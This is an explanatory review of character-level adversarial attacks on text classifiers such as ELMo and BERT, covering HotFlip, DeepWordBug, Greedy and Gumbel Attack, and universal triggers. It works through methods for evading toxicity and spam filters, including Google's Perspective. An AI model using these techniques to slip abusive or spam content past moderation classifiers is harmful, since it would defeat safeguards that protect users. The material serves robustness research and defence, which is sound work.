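# Character-level adversarial attacks on pretrained contextual text classifiers

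## How text classifiers read letters, and what counts as an attack

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A character-level adversarial attack inserts, deletes or replaces single characters so that the classifier gives the wrong label while a person would still give the right one. People did this long before researchers studied it. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) notes that spammers misspell words to get past filters. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes the same trick being used to get hate speech past content moderation.

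Since 2018 most classifiers have started from a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned to predict words in a large body of unlabelled text. The model gives each word a contextual embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that depends on the surrounding words. Much of the research on character attacks concerns two of these models, ELMo and BERT. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, attacked an ELMo-based classifier with the four characters "u^{b", which cut its accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. BERT has stayed in use longer. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, found that many working systems, including ones that screen toxic prompts for larger models, still relied on older encoders, quite often the original BERT.

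### From letters to vectors

A classifier computes with numbers, so its first layer has to turn letters into vectors, and how it does this determines what effect a typo can have. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) took a short film review, "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature", and replaced 5% of the characters, chosen at random, with neighbouring keys on the keyboard. The result was "that loves 8ts characters abd communicates something rathee beautiful about human natuee". Four characters have changed, but a person can still easily understand the text.

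The simplest input layer is a word vocabulary, a table with one row of numbers per word. The model looks up the row for a known word such as "nature", and uses a single shared "unknown" row for any string outside the table, such as "natuee". A misspelling therefore works much like deleting the word. It can hide an informative word from the classifier, but every misspelling of that word usually has the same effect, so an attacker has few options. Occasionally a typo spells another word in the table, and the classifier then receives that word's row.

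ELMo, introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), has no word table and takes only characters as input. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020), which later moved the same input module into BERT, gives the clearest account of it. The module takes up to 50 characters of a word and looks up a vector of 16 numbers for each. (Strictly, it looks up bytes, so its table needs only the 256 byte values and a few special symbols.) Then 2,048 filters, each a learned pattern detector one to seven characters wide, slide along the row of vectors. Each filter computes one number at every position and keeps only the largest. Two more layers mix the 2,048 results, and a final step reduces them to 512 numbers, which are the word's vector before any context is added.

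A filter three characters wide passes over nat, atu, tur and ure in "nature", and over nat, atu, tue and uee in "natuee". The typo probably won't change the filter's output if its largest number came from nat, but it will if that number came from ure. Three quarters of ELMo's filters are six or seven characters wide, however, so on a six-letter word their windows almost always include the altered letter. "Natuee" therefore gets its own vector, built partly from the same filter outputs as the vector for "nature". *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) notes that ELMo has no fixed vocabulary and hence no unknown words.

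Context comes from a two-layer bidirectional language model. It consists of LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state. One set runs from left to right and learns to predict the next word from those before it:

p(t₁, …, t_N) = ∏ p(t_k | t₁, …, t_{k−1})

The other runs from right to left and predicts each word from those after it. Peters and colleagues trained both directions jointly on about 30 million sentences. Each word then has three vectors: the character-based one, h₀, and one from each LSTM layer, h₁ and h₂, with the two directions joined. A classifier built on ELMo uses the weighted sum

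γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

where the weights s add up to 1, and the classifier learns both them and the scale γ for its own task. Because of the LSTMs, a local change does not stay local. The typo in "natuee" alters the vectors of the words before it through the right-to-left network, and a string placed in front of the review alters the vectors of everything after it through the left-to-right one.

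Nobody can write down a complete list of ELMo's word vectors, because any string of letters has a vector and that vector changes with context. "Nature", for example, has one vector after "human" and another after "mother". But the 16 numbers that represent the letter "n" are the same in every word and sentence once training is over. An attack that picks the best candidate from a finite list therefore has to search ELMo's characters rather than its words. Wallace and colleagues did this, searching only the 94 printable ASCII characters other than the space. This excluded the special symbols that mark the start and end of a word.

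BERT splits text into word pieces, units between a letter and a word in size. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 of them. The aim is to keep frequent words whole and split rare ones. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" and "##less", where ## marks a piece that continues a word. If the vocabulary lacks a word, the tokenizer greedily cuts off the longest beginning that the vocabulary contains, then does the same with the remainder.

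This works well enough on correct text. "Communicates" becomes communicate and ##s, which together keep the meaning. In the misspelt review, the same rule splits "natuee" into nat, ##ue, ##e and "rathee" into rat, ##hee, and the vectors for nat and rat are unrelated to nature or rather. "Abd" is in the vocabulary, so it stays whole. The review grows from 13 pieces to 17. Some typos do less damage. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example "robustnesss", which becomes robust, ##ness, ##s and so keeps its stem.

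BERT then looks up each piece's vector in a table and adds a vector for the piece's position in the text and another for the sentence it belongs to. A Transformer, a network in which each position uses information from every other, turns the results into contextual vectors. Every input begins with a special classification token, and a small added output layer computes the label from that token's final vector. Training for a task adjusts all of BERT's weights, whereas Peters and colleagues froze ELMo's language model before training the classifier on top of it.

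Newer encoders still use subword input. ModernBERT, introduced by Warner and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 50,368 entries built with byte pair encoding (BPE), another subword method. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how typos affect such input across five families of tokenizers. With a tenth of the characters or words corrupted, a single character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words tend to suffer more from typos than those that use smaller units, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Even when edits changed the same number of tokens, Tao and colleagues found that word edits moved a text's representation about three times as far as character edits.

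There is evidence that reading characters directly makes a classifier more robust to random typos. When Tao and colleagues randomly replaced 10% of characters, an encoder that takes single characters as its tokens kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity task, while three subword encoders with the same training kept 49% to 55%. But an attacker chooses which edits to make. Pruthi and colleagues found both character and word-piece models more vulnerable to chosen edits than word-level models, since nearly every edit gives a character or word-piece model a distinct input, so the attacker has more options.

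### Loss, gradients and one-hot vectors

To choose edits well, an attacker needs a measure of how close the classifier is to an error. The usual measure is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. For classification, it is normally the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 10% gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

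The gradient gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. This is most of what an attack on a photograph requires. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so the attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Thousands of these changes, each too small to see, together produce a wrong label.

Letters must be represented as numbers before a gradient can be computed for them. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has one place for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. In an alphabet of a, b and c, the letter b is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of character vectors picks out that character's row. The gradient contains a slope for every place, including those that hold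 0, so it carries some information about letters that are not in the text.

Small steps are impossible in text, however. The vector (0, 0.9, 0.1) is nine tenths of a b and one tenth of a c, which doesn't correspond to any character. An attacker has to jump from one character to another, and the slope at the starting point predicts the effect of a jump only roughly. As Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), an attacker can set the permitted distance for an image as small as they like, but the smallest change to a text is one whole character.

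### The attacker's choices

Attacks differ first in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs and has to try changes and see the results. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because an attacker can build a white-box attack on their own model and then use it on someone else's. Wallace and colleagues call this transfer, and saw it in every task they studied.

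Most attacks look for the edits that break one particular text. A universal attack looks for a single string that breaks any text, and researchers call such a string a universal prefix or trigger when it goes at the front. Wallace and colleagues wrote the search as a minimisation over the trigger t_adv:

minimise E_t [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here f is the classifier, t is a text from the dataset, ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, L is the loss measured against ỹ, and E is the average over texts. A trigger is harder to find than a single-text edit because the same string has to work on every review, but once someone has found it, anyone can paste it in front of a text without access to the model.

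Where an attack places its characters also matters. Edits inside the text may damage the words that carry the meaning, so researchers have to argue that a reader would still understand them. Pruthi and colleagues changed only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, because psychologists have found that people cope well with jumbled interiors. Readers can cope with much heavier changes. Eger and colleagues asked six annotators to restore sentences in which visual look-alikes replaced up to 80% of the characters, and on average the annotators recovered at least 93% of the characters. A prefix leaves every original word intact, so the text keeps its meaning, but a string of symbols at the start of a review is easy to notice.

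Word-level attacks insert or replace whole words or tokens. This can change the text's meaning, a risk that character-level attacks mostly avoid. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", a classifier that changes its label has made no error. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted their method to words, they had to add several rules against such substitutions. Under those rules, one or two word changes could make the classifier mislabel only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

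### Counting edits and successes

Researchers usually measure the size of a character-level attack by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo" (a deletion), "Hallo" (a replacement) and "Helloo" (an insertion), and at distance 2 from "Haloo". Edit distance does not always match everyday ideas of a typo. Pruthi and colleagues show a classifier that changes its label for "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" when "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful". They count this as one swap of neighbouring letters, but its edit distance is 2. Putting the four-character prefix "u^{b" in front of a review takes five insertions, because a space has to separate it from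 the first word.

Even within a small edit distance, an attacker has many texts to search. The film review about human nature is 88 characters long without a full stop. If the attacker may use the 95 printable ASCII characters, including the space, the formula that Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived gives at most 16,992 texts within one edit of the review and about 295 million within two. A patient attacker could try every one-edit change to a single review, but trying every pair of edits is impractical, so attacks use gradients or rules of thumb to find the characters that matter.

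The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the classifier mislabel. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. The success rate is 50%, and the accuracy under attack is 45%, because 45 of the 100 reviews are still labeled correctly. Some papers report the success rate and others report the accuracy under attack. Comparing their results also requires knowing how many edits each attacker could make.

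Most of the experiments use one of three English datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, and experiments generally use the version with two labels, positive and negative. AG News has 120,000 training and 7,600 test items in four equal classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

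## Choosing a character edit with the gradient, 2017–2018

Before anyone used gradients to choose character edits, researchers had found that cruder changes could mislead language systems. Perspective is a service from Google and Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is, and in early 2017 its website let anyone enter a phrase and see its score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine toxic sample phrases from the site and altered the insults by hand, adding a dot, doubling a letter, swapping two letters or spacing the letters out. The scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. Writing "st.upid" for "stupid" lowered one phrase's score from 86% to 2%. An edit that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of altered insults. But Perspective was fairly robust to random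 misspellings, and the attacker had to try several edits to find a good one.

*All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) tested Perspective in a similar way. For some sentences with heavy leetspeak (look-alike symbols in place of letters), Perspective returned no score, only an apology saying that it needed more training data for the language.

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) found that random typos seriously damaged machine translation. They tested three German-to-English systems and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

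| System's input | Clean text | One swap per word | One keyboard typo per word | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors built from characters | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Single characters | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Word pieces | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

The misspellings came from collections of real errors and replaced about 40% of the words. Google Translate scored 38.7 on clean German and 18.6 on the misspelt text. Correcting the misspelt text with Google's spell-checker raised the score only to 25.0.

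Training on typos helped mostly against the same kind of typo. After training on keyboard typos, the first system in the table scored 33.3 on keyboard typos and 13.9 on human misspellings, and the latter score was no better than before. The training may have transferred poorly because Belinkov and Bisk's artificial typos included no missing letters, which made up about a third of the human errors they inspected. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later added deletions and insertions to the training text and found that these two helped most with natural errors.

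This damage required an error in a large share of the words. An attacker who wants to change a label with two or three edits has to know which ones to make.

### Estimating the effect of one edit

Gradient-based attacks on images move every input number a small step along its gradient. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried this on a description of a motorcycle. The label changed from "means of transportation" to "company", but the attack also replaced the spaces with letters, producing strings like "aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". They therefore used the gradient only to find the phrases that mattered most, and edited those with common misspellings, look-alike characters or inserted facts.

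HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses the gradient to choose the replacement as well as the position. In one-hot form, changing character a to character b (a "flip") subtracts 1 from a's place and adds 1 to b's. The whole edit is a vector with two entries that are not zero:

v = (0, …, −1, …, +1, …, 0)

If the loss J rose in a straight line, its change would be the slope at each place multiplied by the change there, added up. For the j-th character of the i-th word, this leaves only two terms:

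J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v = ∂J/∂x_ij^(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij^(a)

The attacker picks the position and new character that make this difference largest. All the slopes come from one forward pass, which runs the classifier on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

One of the news items that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked ends "in a mood of optimism". Here are four possible edits to "mood", with invented slopes:

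| Edit | Slope of new character | Slope of old character | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mood → mooP | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| mood → miod | 0.7 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| mood → mokd | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| mood → mook | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The attacker chooses "mooP". The "k" in "mokd" has a steeper slope, but it replaces an "o" that was already raising the loss. "Mook" would make the classifier slightly more confident in the correct label. HotFlip did find "mooP", and this one character changed the label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

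The estimated rise in loss can be far from the actual rise. Liang and colleagues published the slopes for one of their edits, which changed "film" to "flim" in an article about a film. The edit amounts to two flips, and HotFlip's formula estimates that they raise the loss by 0.026 + 0.046, or about 0.07. But the classifier went from 99.6% confidence in "film" to 99.0% confidence in "company", so the loss rose from 0.004 to at least 4.6. When a classifier is almost certain, its loss is nearly flat, so the slope at that point is a poor guide to how steeply the loss rises farther away.

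An attacker can tolerate errors in the gradient's estimates as long as the estimates put the edits in roughly the right order. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) made the flip with the highest estimated rise in loss in every word of a set of German sentences, then compared the estimated rise with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. They took this as support for ranking edits by the estimate, but the support is indirect because they compared different sentences rather than rival edits to the same sentence.

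Insertions and deletions need more than one flip, because the rest of the word has to move. Turning "you" into "yoTu" changes "u" to "T" and the blank after the word to "u". Turning "actor" into "actr" changes "o" to "r" and the old "r" to a blank. HotFlip adds up the estimates for all these flips. Edits with more flips would tend to get larger totals just by having more terms, so HotFlip divides each total by the length of the edit vector, √(2N) for N flips. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that this correction made little difference in their translation experiments.

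### Searching for several edits

The simplest way to make several edits is greedy: make the best one, recompute the gradient, and repeat. The trouble is that the best first edit may not belong to the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising partly edited texts at each step and extends all of them. It scores a sequence of edits by adding the estimates, each computed on the text as it stood at that point:

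score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

Here x₁ is the text after edit c₁, and x₂ is the text after c₁ and c₂.

With a beam of width b and a limit of r edits, the search needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. Without gradients, the attacker would have to try every character of the alphabet V at each of the L positions, which takes on the order of brL|V| forward passes. For an 88-character film review, 95 possible characters, eight edits and a beam of ten, the search takes about 80 forward and 80 backward passes with gradients, compared with about 670,000 forward passes without them.

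In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues improved the scoring. Once the search has made two edits, the true loss of the resulting text can be computed, so they added only the estimate for the next edit to that loss. This worked better than adding up the estimates for all the edits.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, trained a character-level toxicity classifier and counted how many character flips each search method needed to get toxic comments past it. Random flipping needed 56.0 on average, greedy HotFlip 13.8, and HotFlip with a beam of ten 4.5. Using the gradient to shortlist flips and then running the classifier on the candidates reduced the average to 3.2, but took almost three times as long per comment. The wider beam made little difference for most comments. About 15% of them mostly repeated swear words and needed many flips, but on the other 85%, greedy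 search needed 2.24 flips and the beam of ten 2.16.

### The test on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News with the CharCNN-LSTM classifier. Like ELMo, the classifier slid filters along the characters of each word and passed the resulting word vectors to LSTM layers, but it did not start from a pretrained language model. It had 1,000 filters, each six characters wide, and mislabelled 8.27% of clean test items.

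The attacker could change up to 10% of an item's characters and used beam search with a width of ten. Each edit had to produce a string that was not already in the vocabulary, which ruled out changes such as "mood" to "moon" that might alter the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set. Even when they counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and trying random characters did much worse.

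The attack rarely made all the edits it was allowed. It changed 4.18% of the characters on average to make the classifier at least 50% confident in a wrong label. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people could still classify the edited articles by showing 600 items to crowd workers, with at least three workers for each item. The classifier had labelled all 600 correctly in their original form, but half were shown with edits that made it misclassify them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones.

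The gradient matters less when the attacker can edit every word. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues made one edit in each word and compared edits chosen by gradient with random ones. Chosen flips lowered the BLEU score for German translation to 4.50 and random flips to 6.87, while random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones. The gradient had a clear advantage when the aim was to remove one particular word from the translation. Successful attacks on German then took an average of 1.9 character changes with the gradient and 6.5 without it.

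### Training on the attacks

Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate attacked texts throughout training and train the classifier on them with their correct labels. They compared this adversarial training with making random character changes and with adding small amounts of noise directly to the character vectors. They evaluated on the full test set, using only flips.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
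|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise on the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits gave the highest accuracy on both clean and attacked text. Training on random edits barely helped. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy was under 2% after ordinary training and about 28% after HotFlip training.

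Ebrahimi and colleagues still considered the remaining error unacceptable, and blamed it mainly on training the classifier against a weaker attack than the one used to test it. Beam search was too slow to run on every training example, so the training attack computed the gradient once and made all its top flips together, changing 20% of the characters. The test attack used beam search and recomputed the gradient after every edit.

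Their later results on translation fit this explanation. French-to-English translation scored 37.5 on clean text and 5.4 when a gradient-guided attack made one edit in every word. After training on such edits, the system scored 37.2 on clean text and 31.9 under attack. This defence worked much better than the news classifier's, but here the test used the same one-gradient attack as the training. The same system scored only 7.8 on text with every word's letters fully scrambled.

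### Replacing words instead of characters

The same formula works for words if each one-hot vector has a place for every word in the vocabulary. Under strict rules, HotFlip's word version fooled a classifier on only 2% of the film reviews it had labelled correctly. The old and new words had to be the same part of speech and have similar vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.8), and the attacker could not replace common function words or switch to another form of the same word. Some successes were odd, such as changing "good" to "terrific" in a review that calls "Enigma" a good name for an "obtuse and unapproachable" movie.

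The 2% reflects the rules as much as it reflects word-level classifiers. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked a different word-level classifier on longer film reviews and allowed any of the 500 most frequent words as a replacement. Two replacements cut its accuracy by 75%. But one replacement changed "subtle" to "worst", and human accuracy on the attacked reviews fell by 10.5%. For the journal version, Yang and colleagues (2020) restricted the replacements to words with nearby vectors, to preserve the meaning.

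### Attacks that need only the outputs

HotFlip needs the classifier's weights, which a spammer or an abusive commenter usually doesn't have. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which needs only the classifier's output scores. DeepWordBug first ranks the words by importance. One of its ranking methods replaces each word with "unknown" and records how far the score for the predicted label drops. Another takes the score for the text up to and including a word and subtracts the score for the text before that word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it subtracts the score for "This is definitely my" from the score for "This is definitely my favorite".

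DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words by randomly swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter. The choice of misspelling hardly matters against a word-level classifier, because nearly any misspelling turns the word into "unknown". For classifiers that read characters, DeepWordBug ranks characters instead of words and replaces the most important ones with spaces.

With up to 30 edits per item on AG News, one version of DeepWordBug cut a word-level LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8%, and another cut a character-level network's from 90.0% to 30.8%. Thirty edits is a generous allowance, because the average item has about 41 words and the attacker could misspell almost three quarters of them. When Gao and colleagues picked the words at random, the LSTM kept 89.3% accuracy, which is surprisingly high and makes the comparison with random edits hard to trust.

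Gao and colleagues also found that their scores beat a gradient-based ranking, which left the two classifiers at 48.5% and 62.3%. Their gradient method ranked words or characters only by the size of the gradient, then made the same kind of edit as DeepWordBug. The result isn't evidence against HotFlip, which also uses the gradient to choose the replacement.

DeepWordBug's misspellings were more effective at getting legitimate emails blocked than at getting spam through. In a set of emails from the company Enron, 70% of the "unknown" words occurred in spam, so the classifier treated unknown words, including misspelled ones, as a sign of spam.

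Greedy Attack, by Yang and colleagues, also relies only on the classifier's outputs but chooses its replacements. It blanks out each of the d characters in turn to find the k positions that matter most, then tries every character of the alphabet at each of those positions and keeps the most damaging. This takes about d + k|V| runs of the classifier, where |V| is the size of the alphabet, or roughly 625 runs for a 280-character item, five edits and an alphabet of 69. On AG News, five edits cut a character-level network's accuracy from 90.09% to the level of random guessing, which is 25% with four classes. DeepWordBug had left a network of the same design at 30.8% after up to 30 edits, so trying out the replacements made a large difference. The edits are not always subtle, and one turned "satellite" into "satihlhte", but Yang and colleagues found that people classified the edited news items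 about as well as the originals.

Hundreds of runs per text add up when there are many texts to attack. Yang and colleagues' second method, Gumbel Attack, trains one network to pick the positions and another to pick the new characters, after which an attack requires no runs of the classifier at all. The difficulty is that picking a character is a jump, and training a network requires gradients. During training, the method therefore replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of all the characters, with weights

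C_i ∝ exp((log p_i + ε_i) / τ)

where p_i is the probability the network gives to character i, ε_i is random noise and τ is a "temperature". At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one character, so the mixture is close to a real choice but still has a gradient. Gumbel Attack was the fastest method they tested, even counting the training time, but it fooled the character-level network less often than Greedy Attack did.

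Gil and colleagues used a similar idea to apply HotFlip to a system whose weights they could not see. They ran HotFlip on their own toxicity classifier, recorded every flip it made, and trained a small network to predict the next flip from the text alone. The network was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam. They used it to edit 136 toxic comments, making an average of 5.0 flips in each, and sent the results to Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments dropped out of the "toxic" range, some only as far as "uncertain". The hand-made edits of 2017 had lowered the scores much further, but the people making them could see Perspective's score and keep trying. Gil and colleagues' network had been trained only on flips from a different classifier.

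## A four-character prefix against ELMo, 2019

The attacks of 2017 and 2018 needed new changes for each text. Even the network that Gil and colleagues trained to imitate HotFlip produced new flips for each comment. Wallace and colleagues used HotFlip's gradient estimate to look for one string that would cause errors when placed before any text. They attacked several kinds of language system, mostly with words, but against a film-review classifier built on ELMo they searched over characters and found the prefix "u^{b".

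The classifier passed ELMo's word vectors to a bidirectional LSTM, which labelled each review "positive" or "negative". It was correct on 89.6% of the SST reviews. The same kind of network reached 86.4% with word2vec vectors, which do not change with context.

### The objective

The best prefix is the one with the lowest average loss for the label the attacker wants. Nobody can average over every possible review, so to make positive reviews come out negative, the search takes batches of n positive reviews from the dataset and minimises

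−(1/n) Σ ln p(negative | t_adv; t_i)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to "negative" when the prefix t_adv stands in front of the review t_i.

This objective lowers the loss for the wrong label, whereas HotFlip raised the loss for the correct one. With two labels, both push the probability in the same direction, but they weight reviews differently. The loss, −ln p, is steepest where the label's probability p is small, so lowering the loss for "negative" gains most from reviews that the classifier still confidently labels positive. Raising the loss for "positive" would gain most from reviews that the classifier already mislabelled.

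A lower loss does not always mean more errors. Suppose prefix A gives each of two positive reviews a 45% probability of being negative, while prefix B gives one of them 5% and the other 90%. The average loss is 0.80 for A and 1.55 for B, so the search selects A, even though only B changes a predicted label. Attackers minimize the loss anyway because accuracy has no useful gradient, since it changes only when a review crosses the boundary between the labels.

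Averaging over many reviews may not be necessary. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) searched for three-word prefixes using a single review and ten slightly altered copies of its vectors. These prefixes worked as well as ones found with full batches against an LSTM with ordinary word vectors, but less well against an LSTM on top of BERT's contextual vectors. There they turned 25% of positive reviews negative, compared with 43% for the full-batch search.

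### Why the search used characters

To compare replacements, the search needs a fixed list of vectors, which ELMo has for characters but not for words. Wallace and colleagues therefore made the prefix one word of four characters. They describe the 94 characters they allowed as letters and punctuation, but the ASCII range, 33 to 126, also includes the ten digits. This allows 94⁴, or about 78 million, strings. At ten strings a second, trying them all would take about 90 days.

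### The search step by step

The attacker fixes the length of the prefix in advance, since a longer one does more damage and a shorter one is harder to notice. For the ELMo classifier, the search then ran as follows:

1. Start with "aaaa" and put it in front of every review in a batch.
2. Run the classifier on the batch, compute the gradient of the loss at each of the four character positions, and average it over the reviews.
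3. At the first position, estimate how much each of the 94 characters would change the loss, and keep the 20 with the lowest estimates.
4. Run the classifier with each of those 20 characters in place, and keep the three strings with the lowest true loss. These three are the beam.
5. Move to the next position, try 20 characters there in each of the three strings, and again keep the best three. After the last position, return to step 2 with the best string and a new batch, and continue until the string settles.

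The estimate in step 3 is

[e′ − e] · g

where e is the vector of the current character, e′ is the vector of the candidate, and g is the average gradient at that position. It is HotFlip's estimate in another form, because the slope at a character's place in the one-hot vector equals that character's own vector multiplied by g. The attacker now wants the loss to fall, so the best candidate has the most negative estimate.

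This example of one replacement uses invented vectors of two numbers each, where ELMo's have 16. The current character, "a", has the vector (0, 0), and the gradient is (0.6, −0.4).

| Candidate | Vector | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | (−1, 0.5) | (−1 × 0.6) + (0.5 × −0.4) | −0.8 |
| { | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.5 × 0.6) + (1 × −0.4) | −0.7 |
| ^ | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.4 × 0.6) + (−0.2 × −0.4) | +0.32 |

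By this estimate, "u" is the best choice, "{" is close behind, and "^" would weaken the attack. The true losses could easily reverse the order of "u" and "{", partly because the estimate is linear and partly because each of ELMo's filters keeps only its largest output. The gradient carries no information about a smaller output that a new character might make the largest, so the search tests 20 candidates instead of only the top one. The estimates also change as the rest of the string changes, so a character that seems to weaken the attack in one round can still end up in the prefix.

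One pass over the four positions tests 20 strings at the first position and 60 at each of the others, or 200 in total. Testing all 94 characters in the same way without the gradient would take 940 tests, so the gradient cuts the number of tests by less than a factor of five. The gradient helps far more with words. Narrowing the 17,356 words in Li and colleagues' film-review vocabulary to 20 candidates cuts the number of tests by a factor of almost 870.

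Wallace and colleagues studied the search settings mainly on word prefixes. Testing more candidates greatly improved an attack on a word-based sentiment classifier, but beam search added little or nothing in classification tasks. Restarting the search from random strings led to a similar loss each time, so many different triggers probably work about equally well. They kept the beam and the candidate list small because they had limited hardware, a single GTX 1080 graphics card according to the notes published with their code. They expected larger searches to do better, so "u^{b" is probably not the most damaging string of its length.

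### What the prefixes did

Wallace and colleagues ran the search in both directions.

| Reviews | Prefix | Accuracy without prefix | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | u^{b | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| Negative | m&s~ | 90.1% | 52.2% |

The prefixes were chosen using the development set, which is reserved for tuning, and accuracy was measured on the separate test set, so the drops come from reviews not used in the search. In each direction, the prefix made the classifier mislabel at least 42% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. The share would be higher if the prefix also corrected some of the classifier's earlier errors.

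Guessing would give an accuracy near 50% on positive reviews, whereas a classifier that called everything negative would score 0%. The result is consistent with two different effects. The prefix may bias the classifier towards "negative" enough to change the label of some reviews but not others, or it may garble the input so badly that the label no longer depends much on the review. Testing "u^{b" on negative reviews would distinguish the two, because a bias towards "negative" should raise the accuracy there and garbling should lower it. However, Wallace and colleagues report results for "u^{b" only on positive reviews and for "m&s~" only on negative ones.

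A tilt seems more likely, because the objective rewards it. The word triggers that Wallace and colleagues found for SNLI clearly worked this way. Of the pairs in which the first sentence implied the second, a classifier labelled 99.43% as contradictions and only 0.42% as neutral when "nobody" was added to the start of the second sentence.

The search could also have produced a real word, since "dull" and "ugly" are both among the 78 million strings. Wallace and colleagues banned words that express sentiment from their word-level attacks, but they describe no such ban for characters. Perhaps "u^{b" does more damage than "dull". The search may also have been unable to reach "dull", because it changes one character at a time and "duaa" may be no more negative than "aaaa". Their results include no ordinary four-letter word for comparison.

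### Moving to the nearest vector

Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, which is closer to how attacks on images work. The method takes a small step from the current vector e against the gradient g, to e − αg, where α is the step size. That point rarely matches the vector of a real token, so the method then moves to the nearest token vector. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this approach at about the same time to develop a universal attack with words in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, but they measured nearness by the angle between vectors instead of the distance.

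In the two-number example, a step size of 1 leads from (0, 0) to (−0.6, 0.4). The nearest character is "u", at a distance of 0.41, so this method makes the same choice as the linear estimate. A step size of 0.5 leads only to (−0.3, 0.2), where the nearest character is still "a", so the search stays where it is. The same happens with any step size below about 0.78.

Expanding the squared distance shows how the methods are related. The vector nearest to e − αg is the one that minimises

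[e′ − e] · g + |e′ − e|² / (2α)

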